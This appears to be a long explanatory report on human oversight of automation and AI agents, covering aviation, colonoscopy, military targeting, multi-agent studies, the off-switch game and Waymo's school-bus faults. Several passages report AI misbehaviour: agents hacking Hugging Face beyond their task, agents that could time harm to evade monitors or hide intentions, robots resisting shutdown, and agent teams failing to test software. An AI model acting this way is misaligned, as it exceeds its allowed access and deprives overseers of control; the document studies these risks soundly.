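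Boeing also had pilots test the scenario in a simulator, but its engineers reproduced only the stabilizer's movement, not the bad sensor, which sets off several other warnings. On the real flights, the captain's control column shook, as it does to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed. The pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first. PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds* quotes Indonesia's chief investigator as saying that neither the flight manual nor crew training mentioned MCAS, so the Lion Air crew had little chance of recognising it.

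Three crews faced the fault, and each responded differently:

- The crew that flew the Lion Air plane immediately before the fatal flight switched off the stabilizer's electric motor, switched it back on, saw the problem return, and switched it off for good. They landed safely.
- The next crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements over six minutes but did not fully counter the last few.
- The Ethiopian crew apparently used the cutout switches, but the plane was still trimmed nose-down and they had to keep pulling on the controls. About half a minute before impact, the data suggest that the motor was on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

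Four months before the Ethiopian crash, the US regulator issued an emergency directive that correctly told pilots to use the switches and leave them off, but a written instruction was evidently not enough.

These pilots were flying by hand with the autopilot off, and they weren't bored or looking at their phones. Their case supports a different part of Bainbridge's argument, that designers give little thought to how people will do the tasks left to them. Boeing's assumptions were consistent with the regulator's guidance, so the weakness went beyond one company.

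Design was only one cause of the Lion Air crash. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, reports that Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, and that one investigator said all nine had to occur together. The factors included weaknesses in the crew's performance that had already appeared in training, and incomplete record-keeping. Because of the incomplete records, the crew didn't know that the previous crew had faced the same fault, or which checklist that crew had used.

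### Does working with AI make doctors worse without it?

Bainbridge's claim about fading skill is hard to test on accidents because nobody measured the operators' skill beforehand. It is easier to test in colonoscopy, where doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and hospitals record how often they find one. AI can now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

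A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. Nineteen experienced doctors performed the 1,443 examinations. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before the introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, summarises the results.

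That would be a worrying loss, but the study wasn't a randomised trial. The season changed between the two periods, and the patients may have changed too. For example, if doctors tended to use the AI on patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer. The review found no other direct evidence of deskilling in doctors who had worked with AI.

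A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a simpler measure than the number with adenomas.

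| Patients with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, and neither group was significantly worse after the AI was removed. But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 percent to about 23 percent, which is close to the drop in Poland.

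The two studies also measured different things. The Norwegian doctors gave up AI entirely before the final phase, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other patients when the researchers measured their work without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, "deskilling" may be the wrong word, because doctors who are used to a machine that marks polyps may search the picture less thoroughly when it is off without having lost the ability to search it well. An earlier study that the Norwegian researchers cite found that doctors moved their eyes less when the AI was on.

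Any such loss matters more the more often people have to work without the machine. Suppose AI raises detection by four percentage points when it is on and lowers it by six when it is off. Patients as a group benefit if doctors use it in more than 60 percent of examinations. A hospital that always used it would see the loss only when the system broke down.

### Approving what an agent does

An AI agent's user often has to supervise it while doing her own work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents make this supervision ineffective, and that long use of AI weakens the abilities needed to supervise it.

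Part of their case is approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve one action after another stop paying close attention. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one request in a thousand would do harm. The user would see about one harmful request every five working days, among 999 harmless ones. Reviewing these requests is worse than watching a dial that rarely moves in a power station, because each request also interrupts the user's work.

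An agent can also produce material faster than anyone can read it. To judge a single action properly, a user may need to know the agent's plan, its earlier steps, the tools it chose and the exact instructions it gave them. Experienced programmers therefore take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes the tests. These shortcuts are often sensible, but they fail when an agent departs from its plan or gives a misleading account of what it did.

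Mitchell and colleagues add that people who hand over demanding work get less practice at weighing evidence and spotting mistakes. Beginners may never acquire the expertise they would need to supervise an agent. Even experts can rely too much on an agent when they work slightly outside their field, such as when an experienced programmer uses one to write in an unfamiliar language.

This evidence does not fully support their slogan. Many of the studies they cite concern people who used AI to produce their own work, such as essays, rather than people whose job was to check a machine. Someone who writes less may get worse at writing, but looking for faults in code every day might make a person better at finding them. The direct evidence about supervising agents comes mostly from programmers' own accounts and early studies of how they work.

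The most novel part of the argument concerns training. Companies often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well, and may use it to improve the next version. The loop would work like this:

1. A tired user approves plans that sound confident and are easy to skim.
2. The company counts those approvals as successes.
3. Training makes the agent more likely to produce plans of that kind.
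4. The next user finds it even easier to approve without thinking.

This can happen without anyone intending it, much as chatbots learn to flatter. But Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and don't report observing it in an agent. The loop also depends on what the company rewards. When the company uses tests to grade the agent's work, as in much programming, a user's careless approval need not affect the training.

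People might adapt to agents as they did to search engines. One counterargument is that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts and expects the user to authorise each step. Another is that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. Experienced users of Anthropic's programming agent may have adapted, since they interrupt it more often than new users do, but they could still miss an action that deletes a database.

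### The Maven-assisted strikes on Iran

Human review matters most when a machine helps choose targets in a war. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

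The cause of that strike is in dispute. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

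The number of targets is not enough to show whether people could have reviewed them properly. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many people can work at once. If 20 teams had divided the targets equally and worked around the clock, each would have had almost half an hour per target, and analysts may have examined some targets before the war began. To judge the review, an outsider would need to know how many people took part, how long they spent on each target and how often they rejected one.

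The proposed causes also imply different failures. If the intelligence was out of date, a careful officer who checked the target against the same old images might have approved it, with or without AI. Automation bias would mean the officer had good reason to doubt the target and accepted it anyway. The reported warnings would be evidence of that only if they reached the person who approved the strike. Until the Pentagon publishes more, outsiders can't tell whether human review failed because people deferred to the machine, because they had bad information, or both. Amodei's statement that a human makes the final decision is compatible with all three possibilities.

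### When automation helps people do better

Some automation improves both safety and human performance. In the Norwegian trial, for example, inexperienced doctors found more polyps while the AI was running. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review, reports that randomised trials have consistently found that AI helps doctors detect more adenomas. But the gains seem to be smaller in everyday practice. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* suggests that this is partly because some doctors defer to the AI too readily and others stop trusting it after seeing it make mistakes.

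In colonoscopy, the doctor does the work and the machine checks for things she might miss. Automatic emergency braking divides the work the same way. This arrangement works well because the driver stays in practice and boredom doesn't impair the machine's monitoring. In Tempe, Uber had switched off an automatic system that monitored for hazards and given the job to a person. The NTSB describes people as very poor at monitoring automation and has campaigned for years to put collision-avoidance systems in every road vehicle.

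Even a poor overseer may belong to a safer system than a good one did. Suppose a machine fails in a fraction f of its tasks, and the person watching it catches a fraction c of those failures:

uncaught failures = f × (1 − c)

If a machine fails once in 100 tasks and the person overseeing it catches 90 percent of the failures, one task in 1,000 goes wrong. If engineers make the machine ten times more reliable and the person becomes so complacent that she catches nothing, one task in 1,000 still goes wrong. If she catches anything, the new system is safer. So accidents can become rarer even if Bainbridge is right that better automation makes people worse overseers. Waymo's safety record suggests this can happen on the roads.

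Designers miscalculate risk when they let a machine fail more often because they trust a person to catch its failures. Suppose engineers accept a failure rate of one in 100 because they believe operators will catch 99 percent of failures. They expect one uncaught failure in 10,000 tasks. If operators catch only half, the rate is one in 200, which is 50 times worse. Boeing made this kind of error with MCAS. It assumed that pilots would respond promptly and correctly, so it gave the hazard a less severe rating, which meant less strict design requirements. Uber made a similar error when it let its software delay braking for a second so that Vasquez could take over.

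## Should alignment target the agent or the human-machine system?

Suppose an AI agent that runs a company's accounts pays a fraudulent invoice, and the clerk who approved the payment had 200 others to check that day. Training the agent to withhold payments its employer would not want is agent-level alignment, which means making an AI system itself pursue what the people it acts for intend or value. Giving the clerk fewer invoices, or no longer paying her by the number she approves, is system-level alignment, which means making the whole human-machine system produce intended and acceptable results. A sensible company would do both, but researchers disagree about which one their field should aim at, and therefore about what would count as success.

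### Whose goals, and whose behaviour?

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) point out in *Position* that anyone who calls an AI aligned has to say what they want to align and what they want to align it with. Choosing between the agent and the human-machine system answers only the first question.

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment from social alignment and concentrate on social alignment. An AI system is directly aligned if its goals are consistent with its operator's, regardless of its effects on others. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

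In one of their examples, Ted builds a tool for screening résumés and removes race from the training data because he wants to avoid racial bias. The tool infers race from names, addresses and schools, and makes biased choices anyway. Ted didn't get what he wanted, so direct alignment failed. In another, Mark builds software that recommends posts to keep people on a social network. He learns that it is making politics more polarised and carries on. The software does what Mark wants, but it fails at social alignment. (If Mark had minded the polarisation, the same software would have failed at direct alignment too, so nobody can tell whether it is directly aligned by examining the software alone.)

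Mark's case is a strong argument for looking beyond the agent, because better techniques for making software obey its operator would only help him polarise people faster. Korinek and Balwit conclude that social alignment usually needs outside intervention, through laws, social norms, markets or the design of the technology.

Someone who prefers to work on the agent could reply that the software should care about the public as well as Mark. That is possible, because the two distinctions are independent of each other:

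| | Serves the operator | Serves everyone affected |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The software keeps people on the site | The software declines to promote posts that inflame people |
| The human-machine system | Mark's staff and software together keep people on the site | Outside researchers measure polarisation, and a regulator can make Mark change the software |

But Mark could replace software that declined to do what he asked, so the top right-hand cell may not be stable without the one below it.

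Even direct alignment depends partly on people. Korinek and Balwit divide it into three steps: the operator works out what she wants, she conveys it to the AI, and the AI turns it into actions. An operator who hasn't thought carefully about what she wants can go wrong at the first step, before the AI has done anything.

### Aligned agents in a badly organised team

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that behave well alone also behave well together. The study used five Anthropic models already trained to be honest and avoid harm, and its teams included no people.

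For one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents' safety goal was to catch at least 95 percent of cases, and their business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. They couldn't meet both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and catching the required 27 would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

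In some runs, a single agent did the whole job. In others, a manager agent split it into eight parts and gave each to a different coder agent, and the coders could not contact one another. In a second task with the same structure, the agents built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation and attract views. The table shows how many percentage points lower the team's safety score was than the single agent's.

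| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (the most capable) | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12 to 17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12 to 17 |

The gap shows no clear trend as models become more capable. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so a developer can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on a different task.

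The researchers also tried giving the agents a group chat, having them review one another's work, and telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these obvious remedies consistently brought the teams back to the single agent's standard.

Their third finding is that diffusion of responsibility is a likely cause. Psychologists use the term for bystanders who each leave an emergency to someone else. The teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished sepsis software on real data, to notice that it was missing sick patients, and to try to fix the problem when they did notice. Across the five models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than a team. The gap shrank to 4 points once the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested, noticed and tried to fix, so these three behaviours account for 84 percent of it.

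That figure may be too high because another Claude model labelled the agents' behaviour knowing how each run had turned out, although it had to support each label with a quotation. In the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7.

Teams did best when the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system and made one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. This brought the sepsis teams back to the single agent's level and the news teams close to it, except for those using Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind. The written requirements mostly made agents more cautious, whereas the safety lead tested the whole product and fixed it. The researchers also had larger teams write consulting proposals for ten clients, one of which wanted to get round sanctions. In that task, the gap was clear with Opus 4.1,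 until an independent ethics lead closed it, and smaller with most other models.

Changing how the agents were organised changed the results a lot, even though the models stayed the same. This is good evidence that testing agents one at a time is not enough. But the study covers only one company's models, and calling the teams "less aligned" depends on a judgement about how to balance their two goals. A team that missed more patients also saved more money, which was one of those goals. The study used the single agent's balance as the standard, which most people would probably accept for sepsis.

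### Is alignment enough?

Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that harm would continue even if every AI system were aligned with an agreed target. One of his examples is software used to decide where police patrol. Officers record more crime in the districts they visit most, the software learns from those records, and it sends still more officers there. This feedback loop can escalate even if every officer records crime accurately.

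His most persuasive example concerns public offices that accept comments, applications or legal filings. Submitting hundreds of these used to take so much time that few people did it. If AI agents can do it almost instantly, thousands of people can each send a few reasonable documents and together overwhelm the office. Every agent has done what its user legitimately wanted, so training the agents to be more obedient or honest would not help.

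Großmann also imagines a small group of hackers who face an unfamiliar system. An AI explains the system's design and interprets some logs for them. All of this help is permissible, and it is enough for them to break in. He answers the objection that a well-aligned AI would have noticed what the hackers were doing by arguing that people should judge alignment against a target they fixed beforehand. Otherwise, every bad outcome could count as proof of misalignment, and the word would no longer explain anything. His argument is fair, but it also makes his conclusion easier to reach, because any target fixed in advance will leave something out.

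Großmann sums up the problem as "alignment does not compose", meaning that aligned parts need not make an aligned whole. The evidence supports this if it means that aligned parts sometimes don't make an aligned whole. He concedes that the studies he relies on define alignment in different ways, and that none of them established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

His criticisms apply to system-level alignment too. He thinks human values are too varied and changeable to give a single AI a clear target, and a whole system includes more people who might disagree. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, reviewed 281 papers on making language software behave in socially desirable ways. They labelled each paper by the behaviour it aimed for, and the most common label was "underspecified".

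A system also needs a boundary. Waymo's system includes its remote assistants, but it is less clear whether it includes the firefighters who wake sleeping passengers. If it includes everyone the cars affect, aligning the system amounts to governing well, which no engineering team can deliver. A usable target would have to specify which people and machines it covers, which results count, and who decides whether those results are acceptable. Claims of bounded autonomy need stated conditions for much the same reason.

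### Why the agent's own aims matter

People cannot check everything that agents do. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and a person needs two minutes to review one. Each reviewer could check 240 in an eight-hour day, so the company would need more than 4,000 reviewers to check them all. With 42 reviewers, it could check a random 1 percent. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the agents take 100 harmful actions a day, and the reviewers can expect to see one of them. The company can estimate from the sample how often its agents do harm, but checking the sample prevents very little of that harm.

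Automated monitors can select which of an agent's actions a person should see. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, and that developers now commonly use a language model as the monitor. The system around an agent therefore increasingly consists of other AI models, and the system's safety depends on their alignment too.

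A deeper problem with relying on oversight is that an agent that wanted to do harm could choose when to do it. Multiplying an agent's failure rate by the share of failures its overseers miss gives a reasonable estimate of the harm from accidents, but not of deliberate harm. Even if overseers catch 90 percent of accidental failures, an agent that can predict the other 10 percent could misbehave only in those cases and never get caught.

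Jha and colleagues call this concern takeover avoidance. People who hold it expect future AI systems to be more capable than humans, and fear that such a system could hide its real objective until nobody could interfere. If that happened, clearer job descriptions and better-rested reviewers would be of little use.

People can sometimes make up for an agent's bad aims by limiting what it can access. A program with terrible aims is harmless if it can only choose chess moves. How much an agent's aims matter depends on its capabilities and the access people give it, both of which have been growing.

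### A machine that asks first

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes alignment as an assistance game between a human and a robot. Both get the same reward, which depends on what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is, so the robot has to infer it from her behaviour. A solution specifies a strategy for each player, so the game already describes a very small human-machine system.

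In one example, a human and a robot make paper clips and staples. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose a paper clip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two paper clips, worth 1.04. The robot concludes that she prefers paper clips and makes 90, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, she loses 0.04 on her turn, but a robot that understands the hint makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gets a better result by teaching the robot what she values than by maximizing the value of her own turn.

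*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) uses this approach to study when a robot would let someone switch it off. A robot that is sure of its goal has a reason to resist because, in a line the paper quotes from Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In the game, the robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't certain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let her decide. If she always judges correctly, proposing never does worse than the other two options, because she will allow good actions and stop bad ones.

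People make mistakes, so suppose she decides wrongly at a rate e. An action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e.

Deferring is best if she errs less than about 43 percent of the time, which is not a demanding standard. The standard rises as the robot gets better at proposing good actions:

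| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Deferring is best if e is below | Gain from a perfect overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14e | 0.43 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 0.18 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 0.02 | 0.2 |

A robot can have exactly the same goal as a human and still be right to overrule her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not let the toddler switch it off. Human reliability is part of the alignment problem because it determines what a well-aligned machine should do. Oversight also becomes less valuable as the machine improves.

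Several things can change this result, including the kinds of errors the overseer makes. If she blocks a fraction b of good actions and allows a fraction m of bad ones, deferring in the middle row is worth 9 × (1 − b) − 2m. An overseer who approves everything has b = 0 and m = 1, so deferring to her wastes her time and is worth 7, the same as acting without her. An overseer who blocks a quarter of the good actions brings the value below 7 even if she stops every bad one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the original analysis to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot might have.

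Whether a robot should defer also depends on how much a bad action could lose. If that loss were 2,000 instead of 20, a robot whose actions were good 99 percent of the time would lose 10.1 on average by acting alone. It should then defer to anyone who errs less than about a third of the time. A good record on routine tasks therefore doesn't justify removing the person from rare decisions that could be disastrous.

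The robot also has to judge its own reliability accurately. Suppose it believes its action has a 99 percent chance of being good when the true figure is 60 percent, and the human errs 10 percent of the time. It will act without deferring, for an expected value of −2, when deferring would have been worth 4.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct, but one with too little confidence will be ineffective. They found that extra uncertainty reduces the robot's performance more when it has more actions to choose from.

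The game has limits that its inventors acknowledge. The robot makes only one decision, and the human's choice is its only source of information about what she wants. If the robot could learn this another way, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself. The game also assumes that the robot is trying to do what is best for her, which is the hardest part of agent-level alignment. A robot with some other goal would not have this reason to leave the switch alone.

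### Do people and AI do better together?

The value of keeping a person involved is partly an empirical question. In *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should favour systems in which people and agents work together over fully autonomous agents because, they say, people can correct what an agent makes up, clarify vague instructions and be accountable for the result. But making the supervisor accountable doesn't give her control, and it may create the kind of moral crumple zone that Elish described. Zou and colleagues also say that researchers seldom evaluate the person in these systems, so it can be hard to tell whether the human or the agent is limiting performance.

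Experiments that measure both give mixed results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

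Much depended on who was better to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own. One of the experiments shows the contrast with the same set-up and equally accurate AI:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

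Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. In over 95 percent of the systems they examined, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Companies usually mean this arrangement when they promise to keep a human in the loop. It also matches the off-switch calculation, in which an unreliable person makes a good machine worse.

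Those experiments mostly predate today's language models, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found much the same pattern. People with AI beat people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few studies tested the AI by itself. It looks worse than the 2024 figure, but the margins of error overlap.

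AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the new analysis, while the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so many of the models tested are probably well behind those of late 2026. If AI has since become better than people at more of these tasks, the 2024 findings suggest that giving a human the final say would now worsen results more often.

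The comparison is also demanding. Researchers learn which of the two is better after the experiment, but a hospital choosing between a doctor and an AI may not know in advance which is better for its own patients. Picking the higher of two measured scores also favours whichever scored well by chance in that experiment.

How people and AI divide the work seems to matter, since combinations in the 2026 analysis did better when each handled different parts of a task, although those studies may also have differed in other ways. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 result. Explanations from the AI were associated with better combined performance when people also learned whether their decisions had been correct, and with worse performance when they did not. Without that feedback, people cannot tell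 which explanations to believe.

Even where people are no more accurate than AI, they can improve a joint decision if they make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed medical professionals and AI models were more accurate than either professionals or AI alone, because the errors of the two tended to cancel out. Nobody in such a group has to decide when to overrule the AI, a judgement that people in the hotel-review experiment made badly.

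All these experiments measure how well people and AI do a task, and none includes an AI trying to deceive its partner. They are good evidence against adding a person to every decision by default, but much weaker evidence about whether a person could stop an agent with bad aims.

### Do the two targets compete?

Aligning the agent can conflict directly with aligning the human-machine system when the agent serves only its operator. In Mark's case, for example, a more obedient recommender does more social harm. If the agent's goals also account for the people it affects, a well-aligned agent usually helps the system, and aligning it is one part of aligning the system.

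Even then, a change that improves an agent by itself can make the system worse. Developers train agents to keep to their instructions because an agent that acts without being asked can do damage. In the sepsis teams, eight coders kept to their own parts while the finished software missed sick patients. Training every agent to step outside its assignment might have prevented this, but it would have made each agent harder to control. Srinivasan and colleagues avoided the choice by giving one agent wider authority, a solution that only someone designing the whole team would see.

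Jha and colleagues describe similar conflicts between different meanings of alignment. Reducing a model's false statements protects the public from misinformation, but it could also make a model with bad goals more capable. Training a model to write reasoning that looks inoffensive may please users but also teach the model to hide its intentions. The researchers accept that some work, such as filtering training data or having outsiders evaluate models, can serve several aims at once.

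Großmann cites an incident in which both kinds of alignment failed. OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, which the evaluation group METR classed as misalignment. One agent recognised that the attack went beyond what its developers intended, but reasoned "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". A better-aligned agent would have stopped even though its peers continued, and a better-designed system would have given it a way to report an impossible task and kept the agents from reaching another company's computers.

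The human-machine system is the better standard of success, since people care about whether patients get treated and invoices get paid correctly, not about an agent's goals for their own sake. But that doesn't mean most of the work should go into the people and procedures. A recruiter can compensate for a flawed résumé screener by reading some of the rejected applications, but nobody could overrule a flawed sovereign AI of the kind Bostrom imagined. Today's agents fall between these cases. The more they can influence their own supervision, by writing the monitoring software or summarising their work for the reviewer, the more the whole system depends on their aims.

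## What would change if human-machine systems were the target?

A developer who judged success by the whole human-machine system would have to build a good agent and also design the work around it. That would change how it specifies, analyses, tests and designs its products, and what it publishes about them. Waymo's trouble with school buses is a good case for comparing the two approaches because federal agencies have published detailed records of it.

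### Naming who decides

A system-level specification would say who decides on each consequential action, who can stop it, and who has to answer for it afterwards.

In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo reported this to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

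The first known case was on September 22. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, its Field Safety Committee decided on October 30 to send out a correction, and every affected car had it by November 17. On December 2 the company's Safety Board decided to file a recall. Waymo had evidently settled who decides on urgent software changes and who decides on recalls. But its chronology includes no decision about whether to keep the cars away from school buses until the fault was corrected, and the cars received 12 citations between September 25 and November 14.

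The Austin school district later asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the company could be sure its cars would obey the law, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A specification could have required a named manager at Waymo to suspend this service as soon as engineers found such a fault, and stated the conditions for resuming it. Waymo would have lost rides near schools for a few hours each weekday.

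One objection is that naming people in a specification achieves little if they have no power. In the sepsis experiment, written safety requirements did less to fix the software than a safety lead who could change any file. A specification should therefore also give them the means to act, such as a control that closes streets to the fleet.

### Looking for hazards

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find dangers in whole systems. It treats accidents as failures of control, not only as failures of parts. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that a loss can occur even when every component in a control loop operates properly. Waymo's fault in autumn 2025 was close to this. Avoiding blocking a bus and updating how a car predicts traffic are both sensible, but together they sent cars past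 stop arms.

The method has four steps, which *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) summarises:

1. List the losses to avoid and the hazards that could cause them.
2. Map the control structure, meaning every controller, the commands it gives and the feedback it gets.
3. For each command, ask whether it would be dangerous if it were wrong, missing, badly timed, out of order, or ended too soon or too late.
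4. Work out why that might happen, add safeguards, and repeat the analysis on the new design.

A controller can be a program, a person or an institution, so training and government regulation belong on the map too.

Researchers have started to apply STPA to advanced AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives the rule that safeguards must always match or exceed a model's actual capabilities and autonomy. The rule is right but hard to check, because developers often learn what a model can do only after they release it. STPA works better on a system whose controllers and commands are easier to list.

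### One school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 am on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle passed the bus, the assistant answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it followed, and nobody crashed.

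The control structure looked roughly like this:

| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus driver | Traffic near the bus | Red lights and stop arms | Seeing who stops, and camera footage of those who don't |
| Car's software | The car | Stop, wait, drive | Sensors, and the assistant's answer |
| Remote assistant | Whether the software thinks it must wait | "Yes" or "No" | The car's question and pictures |
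| Waymo's supervisors | The assistants | Training, certification, coaching | Logs and samples of their work |
| Waymo's engineers | The software | New versions, including rules on when to ask for help | Field monitoring and citations |
| Regulators | Waymo | Investigations and recalls | Waymo's reports and the school district's |

The hazard is a car moving past a stopped school bus while a child may be crossing. Several commands could cause it:

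- The software drives on while the signals are active, as it did here.
- The assistant answers "No" while the signals are active, as happened here.
- The assistant answers "No" correctly, but the bus driver switches the signals on before the answer arrives.
- Supervisors certify an assistant for questions about school buses before she can answer them reliably.
- Engineers release software that lets one person's answer end a stop.
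- Managers keep sending cars past school stops after learning of a fault.

The list doesn't include cases where nobody replies. A car that keeps waiting for an answer may hold up traffic, but it doesn't endanger a child.

The next step is to ask why the assistant said "No". The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, but its record suggests some possibilities. The assistant was asked two things at once, whether this was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so the "No" could have answered either. Four vehicles had already driven past, which might have suggested that the bus was not picking anyone up. Waymo told Markey in its letter that it measures its assistants on speed as well as accuracy, so an assistant has some reason not to look twice.

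Markey's office also suggested that the assistant might have had no US driving licence or might have seen an outdated image. Neither looks likely. The assistants without US licences work in the Philippines. The car had already stopped for the bus before it queried the assistant, and the bus's arms were still out when the car left, so a slightly delayed image would have shown nearly the same scene.

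| Problem | Agent-only fix | System-level fix |
|---|---|---|
| The software was unsure about the signals | Train it to recognise lights and stop arms better | Have buses send a radio signal to nearby cars |
| One wrong answer released the car | Make the software wait if it still detects a possible stop arm | Require a second assistant to agree |
| The question was ambiguous | None | Ask two separate questions and show a few seconds of video |
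| The assistant may have hurried | None | Stop measuring speed on questions about school buses |
| The fault may recur before engineers understand it | None until new software is ready | Keep cars away from school stops at busy times |

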